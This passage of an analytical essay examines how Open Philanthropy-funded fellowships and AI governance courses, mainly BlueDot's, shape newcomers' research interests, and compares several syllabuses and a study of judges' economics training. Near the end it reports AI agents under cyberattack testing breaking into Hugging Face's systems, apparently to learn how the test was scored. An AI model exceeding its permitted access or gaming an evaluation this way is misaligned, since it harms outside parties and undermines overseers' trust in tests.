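Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows held varied views about those risks. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. However, Politico cited an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

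The original call for applications, from 2021, gives stronger grounds for doubting the denials. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* listed three main criteria besides seniority. The first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", and the others were fit for policy work and some relevant expertise. The organisers published the call on the Effective Altruism Forum and described the fellowship as a way to enlarge the community working in areas where US policy overlapped with Open Philanthropy's longtermist work. For the second cohort, they dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with the funder's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

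Zwetsloot may have described Horizon's practice in 2023 accurately. An applicant could also share the funder's priorities without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone. But the organisers of the first cohort selected fellows partly by their priorities, which would have affected who got in even if Open Philanthropy's staff read no applications. Selection therefore explains some of the resemblance between those fellows' interests and the funder's.

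The Horizon Institute for Public Service now recruits more widely. An effective altruism opportunities board listed its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, but the next round also appeared on a Rutgers University jobs site, where students who have never heard of longtermism might find it.

### Criticism from the right

Two years after Politico's investigation, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, raised a different complaint. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused mainly on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as supporting such controls in her work. Another fellow, while at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had studied how the controls might reduce combined AI and biological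 risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

These examples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the bureau administers American export controls and the committee oversees them. Almost anyone who took a technology job at either would have worked on these rules. National security hawks also support the controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged.

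The outlet's other example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the only evidence of a link is the timing. The fellow may have drafted the bill, explained a technical point to someone who was drafting it, or worked on something else.

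Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host alone decides what a fellow works on. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. The placements are good evidence that Horizon works with both parties, but weaker evidence that it is neutral about which subjects get attention, because a funder that wanted more attention to catastrophic risk would want it from both parties.

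### Influence on a bill and influence on a researcher

A fellow in Congress can influence policy without changing their own interests. Suppose an engineer who already worries about engineered viruses joins a senator's office and improves a bill on DNA synthesis. The fellowship has affected the law but not what the engineer studies. Conversely, a fellow who spends a year answering letters about broadband might write nothing that becomes law, then leave government to study telecommunications policy.

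The two claims therefore need different evidence. To assess influence on policy, one would examine drafts and amendments and ask what the office would have done with a different staff member. Assessing influence on research would require comparing what fellows went on to study with what they would have studied anyway. Politico and the Examiner investigated influence on policy. Even if they had proved that fellows wrote whole bills, that would not have shown whether the fellowships changed what fellows studied.

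Venkatasubramanian, discussing effective altruism's spread at universities, told Politico that it was smart to reach students early because such views "get locked in place for a long time". This is close to the idea that early training fixes what people go on to study, but he was making an observation about campuses and gave no evidence of what any students did later.

The fellowship's structure may work against such a lasting effect. Open Philanthropy wanted congressional fellows who would be happy to work on a broad range of issues, and the congressional offices choose most of those issues. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on checking AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. He presumably picked examples that showed variety, but the first two belong to subjects that had no dedicated reading in BlueDot's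 2023 course.

Washington fellowships are most likely to influence research when they place fellows at think tanks. Junior fellows there assisted with existing projects, so they worked on questions that somebody else had already funded. More experienced fellows could lead their own projects. Open Philanthropy sometimes funded the host as well as the fellow. It gave CSET $55 million before the think tank launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects, and some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

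### The study of a self-reinforcing community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues dealt with research much more directly than the journalists had. Their study of the culture of AI safety appeared in a 2024 special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) noted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The study came out of a critical project, which is a reason to check its interpretation but not to dismiss what it describes.

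Ahmed and colleagues asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the AI safety community going. They treated it as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In an abstract for a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Ahmed set out the four places where they looked for those practices:

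- Web forums and career advice, which bring people in and give them somewhere to talk.
- AI forecasting, in which people estimate when powerful systems will arrive.
- Research papers on AI safety.
- Prize competitions, which offer money for work on chosen problems.

Recruitment and research could reinforce each other through forecasting. A forecast of early danger gives newcomers a reason to join, and some of them then produce more forecasts and papers. Members also take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas into wider debates. Horizon fits this last step fairly well, at least in its first year, when it recruited on the movement's forum and placed people in government.

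The study closely describes one community and, by design, does not examine parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed. This kind of description also cannot establish what a particular member would have studied elsewhere.

Courses are not among the four sites, though career advice comes close. Two parts of the argument apply easily to courses, since BlueDot offered both a community and a body of knowledge, and it introduced people to the field through recent work, some of which it had written.

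The last part of the loop that Ahmed and colleagues describe is harder to extend to a course, because the course's graduates would have to produce the kind of research that later students read. Jamie Bernardi did move from BlueDot to research fellowships, but he was an organiser and not a typical student. Many students could have finished the course and returned to their old jobs, which would break the loop.

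Ahmed later took the argument further. As the hosts of the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarised her view, the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American hostility to China. The early reading lists partly support this, though one included Jeffrey Ding's sceptical view of China's progress, which would have made the issue feel less urgent to anyone it convinced.

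### Complaints from inside

Some people who share the community's concerns also find it too closed. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, researchers described a field whose members often share funders, offices, friends and partners. Transformer, a publication about AI, told readers that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism appeared in an outlet funded by the same network. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024.

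The researchers gave practical reasons for the closeness. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for his own research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Others avoided academic journals because peer review takes months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One reason he often heard was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People who choose colleagues and readers this way can work quickly, but they hear fewer objections from outsiders.

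Most of these examples come from technical research, and AI governance seems only partly similar. GovAI finds outside supervisors through its own network, but people who want to influence a government have to deal with officials who don't share their assumptions, as Horizon's fellows do every day.

Another insider, who had built an AI policy advocacy group with money from this network, criticized its funders in 2025. He checked the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and four other institutions and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought advocates should outnumber researchers. In his view, the network kept paying for more ideas while hardly anybody promoted them, whereas the critics in Politico saw it as very effective at pushing its ideas on Congress.

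### The funder's account of its grants

Open Philanthropy had answered some of these complaints in late 2024, in a public statement by a member of its AI policy staff. He said its AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies and had put most of their money into developing talent and producing basic knowledge. The grants to BlueDot, GovAI and the Washington fellowship are consistent with this. But critics of the training network object to the talent development itself. A funder can leave every policy choice to its grantees and still strongly influence who is available to make those choices.

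The statement also stressed that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and that its grantees often advocated opposing policies. This seems right from the available record. Muehlhauser's proposals differed from BlueDot's course, and Horizon fellows have criticised apocalyptic arguments in print. Such disagreement answers the charge that the funder buys agreement, but people who disagree about an answer may still be working on the same question, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is.

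He said nearly all the US work it funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. In the discussion that followed, he conceded that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, and said his team recommended such projects to other donors. One participant replied that Good Ventures' money mattered so much that its preferences would still discourage people from starting conservative groups. The staff member disagreed, saying the shortage was of promising projects, not money.

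He also warned that outsiders usually guessed wrong about why Open Philanthropy had rejected a proposal. It turned down most applications, for many reasons, including limited staff and a better fit with another donor. That is plausible, but it makes the funder's influence on research hard to check. The former grantee complained that the main AI safety funders used no written scoring system for most governance proposals. If the funder turned down a proposal to study errors in welfare algorithms, the applicant could not reliably tell whether the topic or the proposal was at fault.

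## 2024–2026: What the revised courses include and leave out

Anyone can compare a course's public reading lists from one year to the next. BlueDot Impact's 2023 governance course had no readings mainly about work, discrimination, privacy, concentration of power or lower-income countries. BlueDot has revised the course several times since, and other teachers have copied it, added to it or designed their own.

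### The 2024 and 2025 revisions

For 2024, BlueDot kept the eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. AI Safety Fundamentals put the cost at roughly £600 per participant. It warned that the course might not suit, for example, people who wanted to learn how to deploy AI safely in their own business. Participants would study the risks from future systems, including how AI could interact with biosecurity, cybersecurity and defence.

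BlueDot Impact also turned readings into a podcast, *AI Safety Fundamentals*. One episode summarizes UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, an agreement among 193 countries that sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. This gave AI ethics a reading of its own, which it had lacked in the 2023 course. Another episode is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 and which singles out the risks of frontier models. BlueDot probably wanted participants to know what governments had already agreed. That is a good reason to include UNESCO's text, but participants who read it as an example of diplomacy may not become interested in studying discrimination.

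Other readings from 2024 dealt with how particular governments make policy. BlueDot Impact included a guide for UK policymakers that divides an AI system's life into stages and recommends acting at the stage where a risk first appears. A report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, covered China's AI rules up to mid-2023. AI Safety Fundamentals (2024) explained that it covered China in a more structured way than other governments because participants were likely to know less about how policy is made there. Participants presumably knew even less about policymaking in India or Nigeria, so unfamiliarity can't have been the only reason. China is also a leading AI power, and the course had always focused most on such powers.

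By the end of 2024, the course had a different structure. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)* had eight units, covering in order the technology, its benefits and dangers, the basics of governance, policymakers' tools, the rules already in force, the leading AI companies, ideas for new rules, and ways to contribute.

The new version was closer to a survey than the 2023 course, which had three linked weeks on policy. It added a unit on AI companies and dropped the separate units on non-proliferation and treaties. BlueDot Impact's *How AI Systems Work* still assigns the Ben Buchanan paper that opened the 2023 course's discussion of national security.

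The UNESCO summary seems to have lost its prominent place. BlueDot Impact's *How AI is Governed Today* has four required readings: an overview of regulation in 2024, a tracker of laws around the world, an analysis of governments' strategies, and an article on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. The tracker covers far more countries than the 2023 readings did, but people tend to use trackers to look things up and are unlikely to find a research question in one. After another update in April 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) still described the material as an entry point for "understanding how to reduce extreme risks".

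### Frontier AI Governance

In 2026, BlueDot Impact taught the course under a narrower title, *Frontier AI Governance*. In July, BlueDot gave its length as 25 hours and recommended taking a course on AGI strategy first. By late November, the course had grown to about 40 hours and required no earlier course. Each of its six units takes four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour discussion. Participants can complete the units over six days or six weeks.

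BlueDot's FAQ includes the question of whether its course is about corporate AI governance or AI ethics. BlueDot answers that the course focuses on frontier AI and AGI, and does not teach corporate compliance or companies' internal rules for using AI. It gives no separate reason for leaving out ethics. BlueDot also says the course draws heavily on American examples, but covers the UK, the EU, China and international coordination too.

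The unit list from late August 2026, on BlueDot Impact's *Argue it out (with yourself)* page, runs as follows:

1. **State of Play at the Frontier** covers how to judge claims about AI progress, including those of METR, which tests AI models, and Epoch, which tracks trends in AI.
2. **Power, Windows, and Dependencies** covers who can influence AI policy and when.
3. **The Proposal Landscape** compares overall strategies.
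4. **Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit** deals with very rapid AI progress.
5. **Contested Questions in AI Governance** includes open-weight models and whether to slow development.
6. **Finding Your Leverage Point** is about careers and fellowships.

BlueDot still had six units in November, but the extra 15 hours gave it room for readings that were not there in August.

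The subject of international agreements, one of the field's canonical questions, now gets less attention in the course. In 2023 participants spent a whole week on it. In the 2026 list, it appears in Unit 5 as "What even are the prospects for international AI governance?" BlueDot Impact marked this question as a work in progress on its *Finding Your Leverage Point* page in May, and the mark was still there in August in the list on its *Map it out* page. Another question in the same unit does come with a proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, but someone who took the course that summer had less to read on how countries could check each other's compliance than someone who took it three years earlier.

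Participants now get more practice at disagreeing. In Unit 3, BlueDot Impact's *Face off* page pairs a paper on governing AI through computing power with a proposal for private governance. In the next exercise, participants argue with themselves. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download, with papers on their risks, their benefits to society and China's open models. BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* has readings on restraint, on the best timing for superintelligence and on Anthropic's safety policy. A participant could reasonably end up on either side of these disputes. They all concern the most capable models, though, so a participant could rethink every question in Unit 5 without considering less capable systems, such as a hospital's scheduling software.

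### Concentration of power gets its own readings

The largest change since 2023 concerns concentration of power, which is now in the title of Unit 4. On its page *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, BlueDot Impact assigns *AI-Enabled Coups*, *Extreme Power Concentration* and two broader strategy papers, and allows two hours and 20 minutes for all four. The two readings on power may be recent additions. In March 2026, another copy of BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course listed only one page under Unit 4, and the page with these readings had appeared by May.

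BlueDot Impact's AGI strategy course also covers the subject. *Power concentration* is one of the options in a unit on how AI could cause harm, and its 50 minutes of material again include *AI-Enabled Coups*.

Critics who complained about neglected subjects might see this as progress, though BlueDot focuses on coups, which are sudden, illegal seizures of the state. A company could also become very powerful by lawfully buying its competitors or controlling the computers they depend on, and competition lawyers have studied that kind of power for over a century. The readings on coups direct newcomers towards questions such as who can give orders to a military AI system, while someone who started with competition law might instead ask whether a cloud provider should be allowed to own an AI developer.

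### Who copied the course

BlueDot encouraged others to reuse its work, and in 2024 it allowed student societies, workplaces and groups of friends to run their own versions of the course with its public curriculum and session plans, provided they followed its guidance. Michael Aird, an adviser at IAPS, called the curriculum probably the best public reading list on AI governance and said he recommended it to new staff on his research team. Some researchers therefore read it after they already had jobs in the field, when it could still affect what they worked on.

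Michelle Nie's *AI Governance: Sciences Po* (2024) is a course at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, with slides and activities designed to accompany the 2023 curriculum from BlueDot, a non-profit. Nie took much of the material in the slides from that curriculum, with credit, and published her course so that other teachers could adapt it too.

Nie's course also offers an unusual chance to test the effect of a reading list. She taught it in the June 2024 semester using the 2023 curriculum, after BlueDot had released new readings that May, so two groups were studying AI governance at about the same time with different lists. If BlueDot's participants later wrote more about, say, Chinese regulation than Nie's students did, the news could hardly explain the difference, because both groups had seen the same news. But Nie's group were students at a French university, while BlueDot's had applied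 to an online course, so a researcher would also need to know what each group cared about at the start.

The course description has spread even further than the readings. In August 2025 someone added BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025) to an online learning hub run by the UK's National Health Service. The entry repeats BlueDot's sentence about reducing extreme risks. A health official who took the course would learn about export controls and dangerous capabilities, which could be useful, but might still need help deciding whether to buy an AI tool for reading X-rays.

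Some organisers assume that their students have already taken BlueDot's course or something like it. The *Canadian AI Policy Course* gives BlueDot's course as an example of the minimum background students need, and concentrates on advanced general-purpose AI. *Introducing Deep Dive*, a post by the organisers of a more advanced policy course, says that a pilot had already led participants to write papers that the organisers considered original. The organisers advised groups to discuss every assigned reading but to spend more time on the ones that interested them most.

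A group can also teach governance as a small part of a broader course. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs an eight-week introduction to AI safety with no work outside the meetings, according to its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). MAIA's newer curriculum has one session on governance and liability, which covers tort law (the rules on compensation for harm), computing power and American export controls on China. Two of those subjects were already in BlueDot's 2023 course.

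### Courses that the funder offered to pay for

Open Philanthropy also offered grants for new university courses to bring its subjects to students. Neither Nie nor the Stanford lecturers, whose course is described below, credit such a grant, so some university courses on AI governance may have started without its funding.

These grants could be cheap per student. A typical grant of $40,000, or about £32,000 at the exchange rate a few years later, would have covered around 53 places on BlueDot's 2024 course at £600 each. If a lecturer used the grant to develop a course and then taught it to 30 students a year for five years, the grant would work out at about £213 for each of the 150 students, with the university paying for the teaching.

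A university course might also persuade different people. BlueDot's participants applied because they were already interested in AI, whereas a student may take a politics course because it fits their timetable. A university would therefore be the better place for a funder to reach people who would not otherwise have thought about AI risk. For the same reason, changes in what these students went on to study would be better evidence of a training effect. But the students would be freer to ignore the subject afterwards, since nobody had selected them for wanting a career in it.

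### Abungu's course for ILINA

Cecil Abungu's seminar for ILINA, an African programme for research and training in AI governance, keeps the same basic concern but changes much else. *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* starts from the premise that AI could pose catastrophic risks to human safety. The seminar lasts 12 weeks, with nine on governance and three on how to do research. The readings are as recent as June 2025.

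He assumes less technical knowledge than BlueDot did, and the first class covers what a computer is and how it works. The second includes a video on neural networks from the channel 3Blue1Brown, which BlueDot had also used in 2023. In the third week, participants discuss whether frontier AI could be catastrophic and whether people have overstated the danger. He also asks them why, morally, a catastrophe "would even be a problem". Longtermists have strong opinions about this question, and many introductory courses skip it.

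Abungu's largest addition is the law of liability, which determines who has to pay for harm. One required reading covers Moffatt v Air Canada, a Canadian case in which a passenger sought a refund after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The chatbot was an ordinary product and the sum was small, but a court ruling on such a case has to decide whether a company is responsible for what its AI tells people. The same question will arise when the system is more capable and the harm is worse. Someone who learns about AI through liability may therefore study present and future harms together, without first deciding which matters more.

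The seminar also assigns articles from the EU's AI Act on training data, the documents that developers must keep, and the European Commission's powers to demand information and test models. No week is about discrimination, but Article 10, which Abungu assigns in the week on computing power and data, requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to it.

Lower-income countries get less attention than one might expect. Abungu and his co-authors wrote a paper on why countries in the Global South need to care about advanced AI, but he lists it as a suggested reading, along with a newspaper article on the global divide in access to computing power. He says the seminar doesn't focus on a specific jurisdiction but will refer most often to the United States and the EU. This may be hard to avoid, since the largest AI companies are American and the EU has passed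 one of the most detailed laws. His participants may have more reason than BlueDot's to ask what US and EU laws mean for Kenya, but most of their reading is still about foreign governments.

In the research classes, Abungu teaches participants how to choose a question and divide it into smaller ones. BlueDot's 2023 participants had four weeks for a project, but no title on the reading list suggested a lesson in how to find a project. A class on choosing questions could make people less dependent on the syllabus, though their first ideas would presumably come from the nine weeks they had just finished.

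### A university course at Stanford

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much longer course, with 20 lectures between September and December 2025. Nate Persily is a law professor, Rob Reich a political theorist, and Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo are computer scientists. Two had also worked on frontier AI policy, Reich as an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute and Reuel as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

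Most subjects missing from BlueDot's 2023 list have sessions here. There are lectures on discrimination, on privacy, and on work, competition and antitrust law. A lecture on the rest of the world has readings about India, Africa and the countries termed the "global AI majority". Other sessions cover disinformation, copyright, energy and friendship with machines.

In the session on discrimination, students learn several technical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity means a system approves the same share of each group. Equalised odds means it makes each type of error at the same rate in every group. One reading, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is about trade-offs between such definitions.

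These trade-offs can arise when groups repay loans at different rates. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group would repay, and 30 of 100 from another. A lender that predicted perfectly would make no errors in either group, which satisfies equalised odds, but it would approve 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, which fails demographic parity. Approving 45% of each group would achieve parity, but the lender would have to turn down at least 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to at least 15 in the second who would not. Deciding which definition the law should require is a research problem in AI governance that does not depend on how powerful the model is.

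Stanford students still hear about extreme risks. In the first week, they read *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario of very rapid progress, alongside an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology. Extreme risks get the most attention in the final lecture, which returns to existential risk. Law students could miss it, because the last two classes overlap with the law school's reading period and the lecturers do not expect them to attend.

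Students taking the course outside the law school must also design a test for an AI capability or problem of their choice. The syllabus suggests deception, persuasion or fairness. A student could apply the same method to a standard question or a neglected one. Eugene Kim did something similar at ERA, where he worked on tests for housing discrimination.

### Three reading lists compared

The table below counts required readings and sorts them mainly by title. BlueDot's column uses the 2026 pages for Units 1 to 5. It excludes the Unit 1 pages on evaluating claims, evaluations, METR, Epoch and system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), and the unfinished questions in Unit 5. ILINA's column covers the nine governance weeks. Stanford's column counts each reading once, even if it appears in two lectures.

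| Topic | BlueDot, 2026 | ILINA | Stanford, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and misuse | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Standards and evaluations | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Computing hardware and export controls | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| International agreements | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Company conduct | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Work and the economy | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Discrimination and rights | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 0 | 0 | 6 |
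| Concentration of power | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower-income countries | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Careers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical primers | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 15 | 5 | 57 |
| Total | 28 | 26 | 128 |

BlueDot's figures are minimums because the count leaves out some pages. Judging by the names of those pages, the true number for standards and evaluations is probably a good deal higher. None of the names suggests a reading on work, discrimination or privacy.

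Many readings are hard to classify. Both Stanford readings under concentration of power are about competition law, so they could also count as readings on the economy. BlueDot's paper on distributed training, which can spread the training of a model over several sites, counts as hardware, but BlueDot lists it under the question on open-weight models. Stanford has seven readings on work only if the count includes two news articles in which company executives disagree about jobs.

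The first four topics account for similar shares of BlueDot's and Stanford's readings (25% and 23%), but the two courses differ in the readings counted as "other". BlueDot's 15 include seven on overall strategy, three on open-weight models, two on slowing or timing development and two on the policies of China and the UK. Stanford's 57 include eight on copyright and free speech, ten on what it means to be human and six on democracy. The topic scheme worked fairly well for the 2023 course, in which each week had a definite policy theme, but it is less informative about a course on choosing between grand strategies.

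The lists overlap in places. BlueDot and Stanford both require *Superintelligence Strategy* and two papers on open models. ILINA and Stanford share an article on companies' preparedness frameworks and a paper on the pitfalls of demanding evidence before making AI policy. A few works seem to have become standard among people who teach frontier AI from quite different starting points. This supports the argument that researchers can agree on a question's importance without taking the same course, though the teachers may have looked at each other's syllabuses.

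### Can a short course leave the rest to others?

Defenders of BlueDot can say that no short course can cover everything. The six readings for Stanford's session on discrimination total 218 pages, which at two minutes a page would take over seven hours, or roughly a quarter of the preparation time in BlueDot's whole course. A course that tried to cover every harm at this length would teach none of them well. BlueDot's new title also makes its choice of subjects clearer than in 2023, when it called a very similar selection "AI governance".

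Limited time is a weaker explanation for leaving a subject out completely. A single 20-page article takes about 40 minutes to read. BlueDot added 15 hours to the course between July and November 2026, and nothing in its answer about ethics and compliance suggests that it spent any of them on discrimination or work. It did find time for concentration of power once it had readings that connected the subject to advanced AI. Relevance to frontier AI seems to limit what the course covers at least as much as time does.

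Some other courses do cover the rest. Macaulay Honors College in New York offers an eight-week course on AI literacy with separate weeks on bias, privacy and surveillance, jobs, and the environment. The last week, Macaulay OpenLab's *The Future of AI. Governance and Regulation*, is about policy. No week has a title about losing control of AI, so this course specialises too. A course at Harvard invites guests from three camps to make the case for their own priorities. Some expect great benefits from AI, some fear catastrophe, and some are sceptics who want more attention to existing problems such as bias.

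BlueDot's own catalogue is less help to participants who want to learn more about present harms. In July 2026 its other courses covered AGI strategy, technical AI safety and biosecurity, apart from a two-hour introduction to the future of AI. A 2025 introductory course, described on a BlueDot Impact page, had a unit on risks "from present harms to existential threats", so some beginners did hear about both, but they would have had to go elsewhere to study present harms further.

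A Stanford student can take the wider course for credit. Anyone else can read the public syllabus, which links to most of the readings, but will have nobody to discuss them with. BlueDot's course is free, includes a discussion group and is open to people in many time zones, so a career-changer without access to a university is much more likely to take it.

The defence is more convincing for a single course than for a series of them. Someone might take BlueDot's course, then the Canadian one, and then win a place on a fellowship for people concerned with frontier AI. Each organiser could reasonably assume that another course covers discrimination, and the fellow might still never have studied it. The charge that the field is insular is strongest here, because the people running each stage often recruit from the one before. It would be weaker if fellowships also recruited many people from courses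 like Stanford's or Macaulay's, as IAPS seems to have done when it admitted a student with experience in surveillance policy.

### Three events and the old reading list

Another way to judge a syllabus is by whether its subjects later mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

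BlueDot's 2023 participants had read about something very similar. In the second week, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists an article by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues about specification gaming, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. The third week included Karnofsky's argument that it is hard to measure whether an AI system is safe. Someone who had read both would have been better prepared than most to understand the break-in. The course was less prescient about remedies, since it presented tests for dangerous abilities as a safeguard, and the harm at Hugging Face occurred through the test itself.

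Illinois's audit law, SB 315, also concerns a question from 2023, when BlueDot devoted a week to standards and regulations and Muehlhauser's 12 ideas included checks by independent auditors. ILINA's week on audits and evaluations and the two papers on auditing models that Stanford assigns would also have prepared students for the law.

California's ban on letting AI alone decide to fire a worker is much harder to connect to BlueDot's course. BlueDot had no reading mainly about work in 2023 or, as far as the table shows, in 2026. ILINA's participants could approach the question through liability or the AI Act. Even at Stanford, the readings on work are mostly about how many jobs AI might change or replace. Stanford's session on discrimination comes closer because it deals with automated decisions about individuals. Students in all three courses would have to look elsewhere to learn what an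 employer must do before dismissing someone on a computer's advice.

Two of the three events fit the 2023 list, but that is weak evidence of foresight. If half of all important AI news concerned subjects on the list, the chance that at least two of any three events would fit is 50%. Anyone choosing examples afterwards can also choose ones that fit. A fairer test would be to take, for example, every AI law that a group of legislatures passed in 2026, have someone who had not seen the syllabuses sort the laws by topic, and then compare those topics with what each course had taught.

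The break-in is also better evidence than the audit law because BlueDot could not have caused OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face by assigning an article about specification gaming. But people who learn that audits are important may go on to draft audit laws or persuade legislators to pass them, which would make the subject relevant partly because it was taught. No evidence links BlueDot's graduates to SB 315, but a supporter who cited the law as proof of good judgement would still need to rule out their involvement.

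California's ban on automated firing strengthens the defenders' argument that BlueDot should favor neglected topics. Karnofsky had left jobs to others, and the law shows that people are already working on the issue. But somebody still has to find out whether employers obey the ban, and whether a manager who approves every recommendation in two seconds counts as a human decision-maker. A newcomer could finish research on either question in three months, and BlueDot's reading list would be unlikely to suggest them.

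## What studies of training in law and science show about lasting effects

To measure the effect of training, a researcher needs a convincing estimate of what the same people would have done without it. Researchers have made such estimates for training in two older fields: an economics course for American judges, and the years that young biomedical scientists spend in a senior scientist's laboratory.

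### An economics course for judges

In 1976 Henry Manne, an early promoter of the use of economics in law, started a course for federal judges. His Law and Economics Center ran it once or twice a year until 1998. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) reports that the judges paid nothing, stayed at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. A New York Times reporter described three weeks of classes, held six days a week, that began at nine in the morning and sometimes ended after ten at night. Manne later shortened the course, though never to less than two weeks.

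Companies and pro-business foundations provided much of the funding. Manne recalled writing to eleven large corporations with a pitch that emphasized antitrust law. Ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks, and the last paid a few weeks later. In 1980 the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors and noted that some of them nearly always had a case before a federal judge somewhere. Politico later reported a similar complaint about the backers of AI fellows in Congress.

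The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and more liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne kept the liberals to safe subjects: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." The list of speakers therefore made the course look more balanced than it was.

By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the course, including many appointed by Democrats. One judge, Robert Carter, called himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. A governance course could similarly influence participants who criticise its readings.

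### Early and late attendees

Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, so comparing attendees with all other judges would mix the effect of the course with differences in who chose to go. Judges who never attended had differed from attendees beforehand, and their decisions had been changing at a different rate, so Ash and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. It compares attendees with judges on the same court who attended in other years.

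Suppose Judge A attends the course in 1980 and Judge B in 1984. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the share of cases in which A rules against regulators rises from 60% to 75%, an increase of 15 points. B, who has not yet attended, goes from 62% to 67%, an increase of 5 points. If A's share would also have risen by 5 points without the course, the course accounts for the other 10.

This only works if the year a judge attended has little to do with changes in their opinions. The course was oversubscribed from 1977 until the late 1980s, and Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, so late applicants had to wait for a later session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on how quickly they applied. A judge's age did predict the year they attended, but the party of the president who appointed them did not.

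Random case assignment also made the effect of the course easier to isolate. If judges could pick their cases, a judge who had just taken an economics course might take more business disputes, and the rulings would change because the cases had. Federal appeals courts mostly assign cases at random to panels of three judges, and district courts assign them at random to single judges. Ash and colleagues compared judges within the same court and year, who should have had a similar mix of cases. They also checked that attendees did not get more economics cases after the course. Earlier research had found that assignment was not fully random in four of the appeals courts, but the main results held without those four.

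### How much the judges changed

Ash and colleagues measured language using a short list of terms, such as "externality" and "transaction costs", and software that places words close together when they appear in similar contexts. They scored each opinion by how close its words were to the list. To measure rulings, they looked at appeals judges' votes against federal labour and environmental agencies, a smaller set of votes that experts had coded as liberal or conservative, and whether district judges sent convicted defendants to prison.

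The table gives their main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. "Short term" means within about six years of the course for appeals judges and five for district judges.

| Outcome | Short-term change | Change over all years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language, in standard deviations | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.61) | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, in percentage points | 16 (3 to 29) | 17 (8 to 27) |
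| Conservative votes in economics cases, in percentage points | 30 (5 to 56) | 5 (−9 to 19) |
| Conservative votes in other cases, in percentage points | 6 (−9 to 20) | 3 (−7 to 12) |
| Prison sentences, in percentage points | 6 (1 to 12) | not estimated |

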